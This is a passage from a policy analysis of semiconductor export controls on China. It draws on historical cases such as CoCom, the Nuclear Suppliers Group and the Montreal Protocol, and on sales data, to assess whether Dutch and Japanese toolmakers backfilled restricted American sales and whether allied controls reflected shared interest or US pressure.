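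The legal claim resembled today's foreign direct product rule, and the MATCH Act would make a similar one. According to models of economic coercion, the companies should have obeyed because Washington could cut them off from American goods. But France ordered the local subsidiary of the American company Dresser to deliver its compressors, and Britain forbade several companies to comply with the American ban, so obeying Washington would now mean breaking the law at home. The United States penalised some of the companies that delivered, then withdrew its sanctions in November 1982, when the allies agreed to study tighter controls on technology and credit.

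According to War on the Rocks, the effort failed because the Reagan administration severely underestimated how committed the allies were to the pipeline. They wanted the gas, and the orders came during a recession. American farmers were also still selling grain to the Soviet Union, which hurt the effort.

The dispute suggests that compulsion might not work on chips, but the United States is in a stronger position now than it was then. Alsthom already had the designs for the rotors and could keep making them without further American help. ASML needs light sources from San Diego for every EUV machine it builds, so a Dutch order to deliver the machines would not be enough to get them built. The Europeans also had a large joint project to protect in 1982, whereas the Dutch and Japanese governments would need to support each other over sales for which their companies sometimes compete.

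Disagreement about Soviet trade went beyond the pipeline. Mastanduno (1990), in *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*, writes that the United States and its allies differed over how much they gained from trade with the East and whether restricting it was useful at all. American officials generally wanted broader controls. The allies agreed that the Soviet Union was a military threat, but not on which exports were dangerous.

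### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, delivered large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the electronic controllers. American officials believed the Soviet navy used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom banned such sales, but Toshiba Machine had described the equipment to Japan's trade ministry as a simpler, permitted type.

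An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. The sale became public only in 1987, about four years after the first deliveries. In the basic repeated game, a four-year delay raises the discount factor needed for restraint from 0.5 to 0.84.

The punishment was heavy once the sale became public. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, prosecuted two of its employees and increased the maximum penalties for illegal exports. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary. In 1988 Congress banned imports from that subsidiary and from Toshiba Machine for three years, and barred the US government from buying from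 their parent companies.

The Senate had wanted to ban all Toshiba products, but American manufacturers that used Toshiba's components lobbied against this, and the final law was much narrower. The United States accepted some cost to its own businesses because it cared more about Soviet submarines than the other CoCom members did. It also pressed Japan and Norway into punishing their own companies. The remaining members left the punishment largely to Washington, a form of second-order free riding.

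The punishment probably deterred other companies because the illegal sale earned so little. Toshiba Machine received roughly $17 million for the propeller machines, while Toshiba's American sales were worth billions of dollars a year. Selling chipmaking tools to China is far more tempting, so only a very large penalty would deter it. Toshiba Machine also deceived its government, whereas inspectors and whistleblowers can do little about a government that openly issues an export licence.

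### Nuclear exporters and the two superpowers

India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974. The plutonium came from a reactor Canada had supplied, and India had used technology of American origin to extract it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. The following year seven exporting countries began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Under their guidelines of January 1976, members would not sell reprocessing or uranium-enrichment plants, which produce the material for bombs, to countries that had none. They could still sell reactors to buyers that accepted international safeguards.

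Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that competition among suppliers largely determines whether nuclear weapons spread. A buyer with several sellers can demand a better price and looser conditions on how it uses the equipment. In the 1950s India kept its suppliers worried by telling each just enough about its talks with the others. A British official complained in 1951 that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor, on terms that gave India more control than the French had offered.

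Gheorghe argues that only great powers can end this competition, by forming a cartel and making other suppliers follow its rules. This is easiest when one great power dominates, but two rivals can also do it if they are on tolerable terms. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to create a joint nuclear monopoly in 1946, when their rivalry was intense. By 1975 relations had improved, and together they pressed France and West Germany to join the new group.

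South Korea was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada, partly because it feared that American troops would leave. The United States got France to agree to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant, and the United States threatened to stop financing the reactors it had sold to South Korea. By January 1976 the South Korean government was backing down. The compensation France required amounted to a side payment, like the ones in the chip example.

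Gheorghe reports that seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974 but only two between 1975 and 1990. The slowdown is smaller than these counts suggest, because the earlier period is almost twice as long and includes the United States and the Soviet Union, which no cartel could have stopped. Excluding those two, the rate fell from one new nuclear state every six years to one every eight. Her negotiating records from India and South Korea are better evidence, because they show the same kind of purchase succeeding before the group existed and failing once the suppliers coordinated.

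Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain why the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States had seen France become harder to manage after it acquired nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had seen the same with China. The superpowers therefore colluded to force reluctant states to comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most members from acquiring nuclear weapons. They could enforce it only because most states complied voluntarily, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. Coe and Vaynman found support for this theory in a data set they compiled of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the treaty.

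The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubted part of this explanation in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thought the superpowers reached agreement because each could now destroy the other, and because the Soviet Union above all wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. He also pointed out that both relaxed their opposition when they had more urgent concerns. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's test. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and Defense Secretary Harold Brown said of American objections to the Pakistani nuclear programme, "we will now set that aside for the time being".

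The nuclear group had two leaders rather than one hegemon, and they did most of the punishing, though inconsistently. At first, France and West Germany were reluctant to restrict their sales. Later, North Korea and Iran undermined the controls by obtaining enrichment technology from Pakistan, which was outside the group. American dominance after 1991 seems to have made the controls stricter. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that after the Cold War ended, states could no longer evade pressure by exploiting superpower rivalry, and that this change helped the United States secure the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

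Gheorghe warns in *Market of Doom* that a world with several rival great powers will again make nuclear suppliers hard to coordinate. This is less worrying for today's chip controls because all five producers are on the American side of the rivalry, so hostility between Washington and Beijing may push them together. But a worldwide limit on AI would require China's cooperation, because China also makes AI chips and could supply countries that the five refused. The United States needed the Soviet Union's cooperation on nuclear supply for the same reason.

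Nuclear suppliers also had smaller commercial stakes. They gave up a few sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants but kept selling reactors. A comparable rule for chips would ban sales of EUV machines but allow sales of most other tools.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans when two chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States then accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. It banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, without waiting for an international agreement. The European Community refused to take similar measures, and Europe overtook the United States as the largest source of emissions.

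In Olson's terms, the group was privileged. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces American government estimates, taken from the economist Scott Barrett, of what the United States would gain from carrying out the protocol.

| | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 | Benefit to the United States ($ billion, 1985 prices) | Cost to the United States ($ billion) |
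|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% | – | – |
| The United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% | 1,373 | 21 |
| All parties carry out the protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% | 3,575 | 21 |

Acting alone would have returned about 65 times its cost. The estimates depend on projections of skin cancer deaths up to 2165, and Sunstein acknowledges that the Environmental Protection Agency may have had an interest in making the agreement look good. But even if the agency overstated the benefits of acting alone tenfold, they would still have exceeded the cost.

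The table also shows how little a privileged group can get from one member's effort. American action alone would mainly have provided a few decades of better protection. By 2100 the ozone layer would have been almost as thin as if nobody had acted, because other countries' emissions would have grown. The United States stood to gain another $2.2 trillion if the rest of the world joined, which helps explain why it campaigned so hard for a treaty after cutting its own emissions.

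European governments, influenced by producers such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries, first offered only a freeze and then accepted the 50 per cent cut as a compromise. Developing countries got ten extra years and a fund that began with $400 million. The protocol also had two provisions that made free riding harder. It would take effect only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to commit to a coalition too small to matter. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later to stop selling to them, so a country that stayed out lost access to most of the market. Sunstein says these trade sanctions created a strong incentive to comply, although he gives more weight to the favourable costs and benefits.

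Companies' ability to profit from the agreement also helped. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international limits from 1986, after progress on substitutes. It wanted broad participation so that production would not move to countries outside the treaty. Imperial Chemical Industries later saw the same opportunity. By contrast, a company that stops selling etching machines to China has no substitute product to offer the same customers. The shared threat was also easier to accept, since scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and almost everyone understands skin cancer. No comparable official estimate exists for restrictions on AI.

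### Martin's study of sanctions

Three cases are too few to show which conditions matter most. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Lisa Martin analysed 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945, measuring how far other countries joined the state that led each effort. She then used case studies to check whether governments had acted for the reasons her statistics suggested. The case studies covered human rights sanctions in Latin America, the Falklands War, Western controls on technology and the Siberian pipeline.

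Martin found more cooperation when an international institution had called for the sanctions and when the leading state bore visible costs of its own. She argued, much as Stone and colleagues later did, that bearing these costs made the leading state more credible. The American sanctions over Afghanistan and Poland fit this pattern.

The Falklands case shows that an institution can help states cooperate without a hegemon. After Argentina invaded the islands in April 1982, the European Community banned Argentine imports within about two weeks. Britain did not dominate the Community, and most other members had little at stake in the South Atlantic. Martin argued that they joined because they were also bargaining with Britain over the Community's budget and farm prices, and could link the issues. The coalition weakened in May, when Italy and Ireland stopped taking part.

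Both findings are correlations, and the seriousness of a crisis could explain them. A grave threat may persuade the leader to accept losses, the institution to act and the allies to join, even if none of these influences the others. The case studies make this explanation less likely but do not rule it out. If Martin is right, the chip producers have one of the two advantages, because American toolmakers gave up Chinese sales before their allied competitors did. They lack the other, because the five have no institution of their own that could call for a restriction or link it to other bargains.

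### Supplier groups that failed

CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Montreal Protocol are famous partly because they formed at all. Anyone who studies only groups like these will overestimate how often suppliers cooperate. Martin's data are better because they include sanctions that attracted little support, but they leave out sanctions that no government started.

The successful groups also had some earlier failures, which help to correct the bias. Nuclear suppliers competed for two decades before 1975, and talks on CFCs were deadlocked through 1984. The nuclear suppliers succeeded after the Indian test and the CFC talks after the discovery of the ozone hole, much as CoCom's longest lists followed the outbreak of war in Korea. Neither success came from a fall in the number of suppliers.

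An attempt to limit conventional arms sales failed in a group uncomfortably similar to the chip producers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, which sold most of the world's exported arms, began talks on limiting sales to the Middle East. The group was small, and the United States was more dominant than at any time since the 1940s. But every member had valuable customers in the region, and American companies kept winning large orders there during the talks. In September 1992 President Bush approved the sale of 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan. China withdrew in protest, and the talks collapsed.

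## Whether allied firms sold what American firms could not

The arms exporters of 1991 valued their Middle Eastern customers more than an agreement, and toolmakers have had a similar customer in China. Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in the 2024 financial year, two years after Washington began restricting what they could buy. If Dutch and Japanese companies won some of those orders because American rivals had to refuse them, that was backfilling, and the sceptics have a real example. But Chinese companies also had good reason to buy from every supplier before the rules tightened again, and company accounts don't show which reason explains a sale.

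### What each government can forbid

Washington has four kinds of control on chip technology. An item control requires a licence for a listed product. An end-user control requires one for goods going to a company named on the Commerce Department's Entity List. An end-use control covers unlisted goods if the buyer will use them for a particular purpose, such as making advanced chips. A services control limits what Americans may do for a Chinese factory, including repairs to machines it already owns.

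In early 2025, CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* compared these powers with those of American allies. The table is based on that comparison, updated for one later change in Taiwan.

| Control | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Yes, including many goods made abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with some rules aimed at China |
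| End users | Yes | Only through sanctions | Only for weapons programmes and some military uses | Limited | Limited, but covers Huawei and SMIC since June 2025 |
| End uses | Weapons and advanced chipmaking | Weapons and military uses, possibly more under EU law | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
| Services | Weapons and advanced chipmaking | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction, plus a law against leaking industrial technology | Weapons of mass destruction, plus other rules on helping Chinese chipmakers |

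The Dutch and Japanese governments needed no new legislation to restrict exports of chipmaking tools in 2023. The Dutch relied on a public-security clause in EU law and the Japanese on a 1949 trade act, so CSIS doubts that a lack of legal powers alone explains why allies have done less. In licensing, American officials normally presume they will refuse a licence for a controlled chip, but Japan did not adopt that presumption for its tool controls.

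Backfilling is easiest with tools that can make both old and new kinds of chip. The three toolmaking governments have broadly similar China-wide controls on several dozen types of machine that only advanced production needs. Outside that group, an American company needs a licence to sell to a listed buyer such as SMIC or the memory-chip maker YMTC, and a Dutch or Japanese company usually doesn't. (The two governments do restrict some specified tools for particular buyers.)

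American companies have also used gaps in the rules. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published in November 2024, compared the three largest American toolmakers' sales to China with customs records of equipment exports from the United States to China. Sales were 1.6 times exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. The companies were shipping more from plants in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and industry sources told CSIS that they had begun doing so largely to avoid the controls legally. An American company can therefore use a foreign plant to fill an order it could not legally ship from the United States, without any help from an ally.

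### Sales to restricted companies

The best figures on sales by customer come from *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee obtained records from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, which together hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking tools.

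The toolmakers' revenue from China was $38 billion in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of their total. The committee's percentages imply that their sales to the rest of the world fell by more than a tenth over the same two years. This fits what some of the toolmakers told the committee, which was that customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023, so the companies used the free capacity to ship delayed Chinese orders.

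The committee wants China-wide bans on many more tools, and wants Washington to use the foreign direct product rule if allies refuse to match them. It relied on the companies' own figures, did not investigate whether any sale was illegal, and accused nobody of breaking the law.

Finding 4 of the study covers sales to Chinese companies that were already on one of three American government lists when they bought the equipment. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold these companies a combined $786 million of equipment, Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. American sales had fallen by 56 per cent since 2022, while combined Dutch and Japanese sales had more than tripled. A footnote contradicts the American decline, reporting a 16 per cent rise over the same two years under the same definition. This may be because two of the committee's definitions were confused in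 the footnote, but the underlying records are not public.

Some of the Dutch and Japanese increase did not require new orders. When Washington put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, ASML's existing sales to YMTC began to count as sales to a restricted company. American companies' existing sales to YMTC began to count too, yet their total still fell (if the main text is right), so the controls evidently reduced their sales.

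The difference almost disappears if one also counts customers that Washington restricted later, up to February 2025. The committee gives this comparison only for Lam and KLA, because Applied Materials supplied its data in another form.

| Share of worldwide revenue in 2024 | Lam and KLA | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| From companies already restricted | 2% | 9% |
| From companies restricted afterwards | 18% | 10% |
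| Total | 20% | 19% |

American firms sold just as much to these customers, but mostly before they were restricted. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to already restricted companies fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that some new customers were taking the place of the restricted ones. If so, Chinese buyers had found a way to keep their American supplier and had less need of a Japanese one.

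American firms could sometimes still sell to companies on the Entity List. From 2021 to 2024, two of the five toolmakers applied for 262 American licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. Commerce approved 149, refused 27, and either left the rest pending or returned them without a decision. The approved goods were probably for making older kinds of chip.

The committee found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted companies fell slightly in the first months of 2025 but stayed above their 2022 level. It could not tell whether the two companies were holding back, postponing deliveries or adjusting temporarily to new American listings.

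### Telling backfilling from stockpiling

CSIS gives good reason to doubt that backfilling explains the whole rise in Dutch and Japanese sales. The three big American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figure is an estimate. The same was broadly true of ASML and the two leading Japanese companies. CSIS thinks the most likely explanation is that Chinese factories bought early because they expected further controls. In the summer of 2024, the heads of ASML and ASM International, another Dutch toolmaker, said that Chinese customers would probably slow their purchases while they absorbed what they had bought, and a Lam executive described customers building up inventory.

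But rising American sales don't rule out backfilling. In the invented example below, American and Japanese companies sell etching tools to two groups of Chinese factories, and Washington puts one group on the Entity List at the end of the first year.

| Buyer | Seller | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted factories | American companies | 200 | 280 |
| Unlisted factories | Japanese companies | 100 | 140 |
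| Listed factories | American companies | 100 | 40 |
| Listed factories | Japanese companies | 50 | 110 |
| All factories | American companies | 300 | 320 |
| All factories | Japanese companies | 150 | 250 |

The unlisted factories buy 40 per cent more from everybody, which is stockpiling. At the same rate, the listed factories would have bought 140 from American companies and 70 from Japanese ones. They actually bought 40 and 110. American companies therefore lost 100 in sales, and Japanese companies replaced 40 of that. The listed factories either went without the other 60 or bought it elsewhere, perhaps from Chinese toolmakers. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, reports that nine of the ten publicly traded Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026.

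Company totals do not show this. Both countries' sales to China rose, as they did in the CSIS data, so the bottom two rows alone cannot show whether Japan backfilled anything. The useful comparison is between sales of the same type of tool to listed and unlisted factories, before and after the listing.

The committee's figures come closer to that comparison than the CSIS totals do, because they separate out restricted buyers. Stockpiling by itself cannot easily explain why those buyers would purchase less from American companies and more from Dutch and Japanese ones. But the committee does not publish sales by type of tool, and its list of restricted companies changes from year to year. Lam's experience also points to a flaw in the comparison. If a listed factory buys through an unlisted partner, its purchases are counted with those of unlisted factories and exaggerate the stockpiling there.

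The surge in China's imports of chipmaking tools in 2023 shows how easily stockpiling can be mistaken for backfilling. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls in March, but Japan did not enforce its rules until July and the Netherlands until September. According to customs figures cited by CSIS, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking tools in June and July 2023, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. No American company makes lithography machines that could have filled those orders, so ASML's increase was mainly due to stockpiling before the Dutch controls took effect.

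### How much could have been backfilling

For the same reason, most of the $4.2 billion that ASML and Tokyo Electron received from restricted companies in 2024 did not replace American sales. ASML has some smaller products that compete with American ones, but the House Select Committee on the CCP accepts that American companies offer no real competition in lithography. A DUV machine sold to SMIC does not replace an American one, though the sale may well defeat the purpose of the American controls.

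ASML has in a sense replaced its own restricted sales to China with sales of an older machine. After the Dutch government restricted its newest DUV machines, Chinese orders for two of them, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, dropped to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which a Chinese factory can also use to make seven-nanometre chips, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. By then China was buying 70 per cent of the immersion DUV machines (the more advanced kind) that ASML sold, up from 26 per cent in 2022.

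Tokyo Electron does compete directly with Applied Materials, Lam and KLA. If all $1.23 billion of its sales to these customers had replaced American sales, the backfilling would have equalled about 3 per cent of what China spent with the five companies that year. The actual figure was surely lower, because Tokyo Electron also sells these customers machines for coating wafers with photoresist, a market in which it has few rivals, and because it had supplied some of them before Washington listed them.

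That estimate leaves out smaller Japanese, Dutch and South Korean toolmakers, which the committee did not study. It also leaves out Chinese companies that avoided American suppliers out of caution, though Washington had not restricted them. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to YMTC, more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, were working to remove American technology from its operations. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers were asking toolmakers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the work. A Japanese company that wins such an order has gained from American policy, even though no American rule stopped its American competitor from selling.

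Even a small amount of backfilling can do a lot of damage if it supplies the one type of machine that a factory lacks. A few Japanese etching tools might let the factory use otherwise idle equipment worth many times as much. The sceptics' case therefore depends less on the value of the sales than on whether the factory could have managed without the Japanese machines.

### Sales since 2024

ASML's dependence on China has fallen since the years the committee studied. China provided 36 per cent of the company's revenue in 2024 and 27 per cent in 2025. In October 2025, ASML expected its Chinese sales to decline significantly in 2026 (Taipei Times, 2025). It expected China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue that year, according to an article in a Chinese state newspaper (Zhang, 2026).

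Chinese factories are still spending roughly as much with ASML as they did, while other customers are buying far more. Heise's *Lithography systems* calculated that ASML was heading for revenue of about €32.5 billion in 2025, and ASML (2026) forecast in July that its 2026 revenue would be €43 billion to €45 billion. A Chinese share of 27 per cent of the 2025 figure and a share of 20 per cent of the 2026 figure both come to nearly €9 billion. A single quarter is weak evidence of any rule's effect, since the Chinese share jumped from 27 to 42 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to TrendForce.

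Tokyo Electron's China business weakened earlier. China accounted for 34.3 per cent of its sales in January to March 2025, down 8.4 percentage points in a quarter, according to AllMind's transcript of its results call, *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The company said it had delivered some orders early and that investment by newer Chinese customers had peaked. This may explain part of the fall in sales to restricted companies that the committee noticed in the same months, in which case that fall would be poor evidence of Japanese restraint. Later in 2025 Tokyo Electron cut its profit forecast for the year to March 2026, partly because of slower Chinese sales, as Chiang and Hsiao report in *Tokyo Electron revises profit outlook amid China sales slowdown and market shifts*. By November 2026 it predicted that annual operating profit would grow by nearly 90 per cent because of demand for AI hardware,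 according to Chiang (2026) in *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong*.

The AI boom reduces the sales a toolmaker loses by refusing Chinese orders. In 2023, when other customers were cutting back, a toolmaker that turned down a Chinese order might have had nobody else to sell to. In October 2026, Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reported that ASML had more demand than it could meet. A machine that ASML does not sell to China may therefore go to another customer. ASML's previous chief executive similarly argued in 2022 that if governments shut China out, companies would build the factories elsewhere and ASML's sales in 2030 would be much the same.

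This works less well for older machines. Few companies outside China want to build factories for older chips, because they fear that Chinese competitors will flood the market. China bought almost two thirds of the simplest DUV machines ASML sold in 2024. ASML's current chief financial officer also argues that banning further DUV sales would speed up China's development of its own machines, and that ASML would permanently lose customers as a result. If AI spending fell, the temptation to sell to China would return, as in 2023.

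### Memory chips and Taiwanese factories

South Korean memory makers have less legal room than Japanese toolmakers to sell what American firms cannot. Since December 2024 the foreign direct product rule has also covered high-bandwidth memory, and South Korea lacks Japan's exemption from the rule. An American refusal to license that memory therefore applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as to Micron.

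Forecasts of Huawei's production suggest that nobody was expected to make up China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory. In one analysis cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP, Huawei would make 800,000 of its best AI chips in 2025 from stockpiled parts, but only about 300,000 in 2026 if the shortage continued. American officials estimated that it would make at most 200,000 in 2025. These forecasts are weaker evidence than the toolmakers' accounts because they don't record what South Korean companies sold.

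Taiwan's main case involves deception. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but in 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered it, and TSMC had not taken over an order that an American factory refused. Better checks on customers would help prevent this kind of evasion, whereas backfilling by toolmakers is usually legal and continues until the government concerned changes its rules.

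### Records that would measure the effect

The most direct measurement would start with the licences that Commerce refused. For each refusal, investigators could check whether a Dutch or Japanese company later delivered a comparable machine to the same factory. They would need to know the type of tool, the delivery date, the final user and whether the factory had installed the machine, because an uninstalled machine has not yet replaced the American one.

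Washington's listings of December 2024 offer another test. They included three Chinese chipmakers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, that had each been among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. American companies then needed licences to supply them, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell them most tools. If Tokyo Electron's sales of etching and deposition tools to the three rose in 2025 by more than its sales to similar unlisted factories, while American sales to the three fell, that would be good evidence of backfilling, and the size of the difference would indicate how much. If Tokyo Electron also sold them less, the Japanese government or the company itself may have been limiting sales without a legal requirement. The toolmakers have these figures, and Congress has already obtained similar ones for earlier years.

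## Whether Dutch and Japanese controls came from shared interest or American pressure

Sales records can show whether allied companies filled orders that American ones had to refuse, but not why the Dutch and Japanese governments imposed controls. Their reasons affect how long the controls are likely to last. The two governments may keep the controls after Washington loses interest if they wanted them for their own security. If they only gave in to threats, they will probably drop the controls when the threats stop, and a later agreement to limit AI would depend on continued American threats.

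### The negotiations of 2022 to 2024

The Dutch government stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019, after lobbying by the first Trump administration. American companies kept selling China deposition and etching tools. With enough of these tools, a factory can expose each layer several times on an older DUV machine and produce finer lines than one pass allows. According to Dylan's study of the negotiations, the Dutch had long worried that American tools were helping Chinese companies make up for the missing EUV machines. For three years, the Netherlands gave up EUV sales to China while American companies sold tools that made the restriction less effective.

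The American rules of October 2022 dealt with that complaint and hurt the American toolmaker Lam Research more than its competitors. Alan Estevez of the Commerce Department said that month that allies wanted to see the United States put "skin in the game", and called the rules a "down payment". A former official told Dylan that the rules were a bet that the Dutch would agree fairly quickly. But Dylan concludes that Washington would not have imposed them unless it expected them to set back Chinese chipmaking. Other states owe little in return for a sacrifice that a state would have made for its own reasons. Reuben and Riedl suspected something similar of the players in their experiment.

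Washington needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation quite badly. CSIS estimated in early 2023 that China would probably take decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly left these types of tool to the Americans because catching up would have cost billions of dollars for a small share of the market. With the Americans gone from China, the chance of a monopoly there might have justified the expense for them.

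President Biden raised DUV machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, at the White House in January 2023. Later that month his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal with the Dutch and the Japanese. None of the three governments published it, and some officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because they had not settled all the details. People who knew the terms confirmed to CSIS that the allies would restrict advanced lithography machines and would not sell replacements for the tools that American companies had stopped selling. CSIS thought the governments kept the deal quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

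The allies may also have received a small private benefit. In December 2022 Commerce blacklisted SMEE, China's leading lithography company, which made it harder for SMEE to buy parts. CSIS thought this probably helped win Dutch and Japanese support. A government asked to give up lithography sales has an interest in slowing the company that hopes to take those sales.

Both allies introduced their rules in 2023, and Japan's covered 23 types of tool. The Dutch rule for lithography machines depended on overlay, which measures in nanometres how far a machine may misalign one layer of a circuit with the layer below.

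| ASML machines | Overlay | Restrictions on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | – | Netherlands, since 2019 |
| NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i | 1.5 nm or less | Netherlands, from September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i, 1980i | Over 1.5 and up to 2.4 nm | United States, under rules issued in October 2023, for factories making advanced chips; Netherlands, from September 2024 |

The first dispute came within weeks. In September 2023 the Dutch government gave ASML licences to keep shipping newly restricted machines to China through January 2024. According to reports cited by Dylan, ASML shipped 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. American officials thought the Dutch had promised otherwise. One told Dylan that the Dutch commitment was "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, that November. According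 to another American official, Wennink blamed his own government, which had not expected ASML to sell so many machines. The Dutch withdrew the licences for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in January 2024. They were due to expire that month anyway, so the withdrawal probably stopped few deliveries.

This looks like the monitoring problem that Keohane described. It was not backfilling, because no American company makes such machines. The three governments' bargain had no text that anyone could read, so each could sincerely believe its own version. The Americans noticed the shipments within about two months, much faster than CoCom's members learned of the Toshiba sale. But ASML kept the money, so quick detection did little to discourage such sales.

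In October 2023 Washington claimed authority over the older machines in the table by lowering its threshold for American parts to zero. The obvious explanation is that it had lost patience. Dylan also considers a friendlier one, that the rule protected the Dutch from retaliation by letting them tell China they were acting under compulsion. The first explanation fits better with the Dutch decision in September 2024 to require licences for the same machines themselves, because this restored their authority but meant they could no longer claim that Washington was compelling them.

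In December 2024, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to many tools but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. A few weeks later, the Dutch government announced that it would require licences for more measuring and inspection machines from April 2025. Each time, allied rules took effect four to eleven months after the American ones. Governments under pressure would behave like this, but so would governments willing to restrict sales as long as they didn't have to go first.

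### What the negotiators said afterwards

Dylan tried to separate these explanations by spending a few weeks interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials who were involved, then sorting their answers into categories. He had led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In his text, which previews a longer paper, he doesn't name the officials or say how many he interviewed, so it is safest to treat the sample as small.

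Dylan concludes from his interviews that the Netherlands would not have restricted DUV machines on the same timetable without American pressure. A former American official told him that "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Dutch attitudes to China were hardening at the time, but Dutch policy focused on imports from China much more than on exports to it. The restrictions also threatened ASML's suppliers as well as its own profits. ASML spent €16 billion on suppliers in 2024, most of them in the Netherlands and elsewhere in the EU.

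The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, insisted in November 2022 that the United States could not simply impose its wishes, because it needed the Dutch too. Some interviewees thought the Dutch negotiated well, citing Rutte's personal attention, close cooperation with ASML and a small group of officials who could argue the technical details. Dylan reports that the two sides had agreed the whole timetable in advance, so the months between the deal and the Dutch rules do not show that the Dutch won a delay.

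The former American officials said they held back mainly because of the alliances, not because they feared Dutch retaliation. Sullivan has said publicly of allies that "you work with them rather than coerce them". Several of the officials now think they should have pushed harder or sooner, partly because of how much ASML shipped in 2023.

Both groups of interviewees have reasons to exaggerate the pressure. Americans who regret their patience may want to show that firmness worked. Dutch officials who say they had no choice avoid blame from ASML and from China. A finding that the Dutch acted freely would have been more surprising and therefore more convincing. Dylan's finding of American pressure is still credible because every new Dutch restriction came after an American one.

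A government will restrict sales if its own security gain, plus whatever it would suffer for refusing, is greater than its losses from the restrictions. The interviews suggest that in 2023 the Dutch security gain was too small by itself, but they don't show that it was zero or that the Dutch would never have acted. When Schreinemacher announced the controls to parliament, she justified them on grounds of national and international security, and she may have been sincere even if she would have waited without American pressure.

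### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan had stronger reasons of its own than the Netherlands did to restrict exports to China. It has a territorial dispute with China, and during a confrontation in 2010 China held up shipments of rare earth metals to Japan. In May 2022, five months before the American controls, the Japanese parliament passed a law on economic security. That December the government's new National Security Strategy called China's conduct the greatest strategic challenge Japan had faced.

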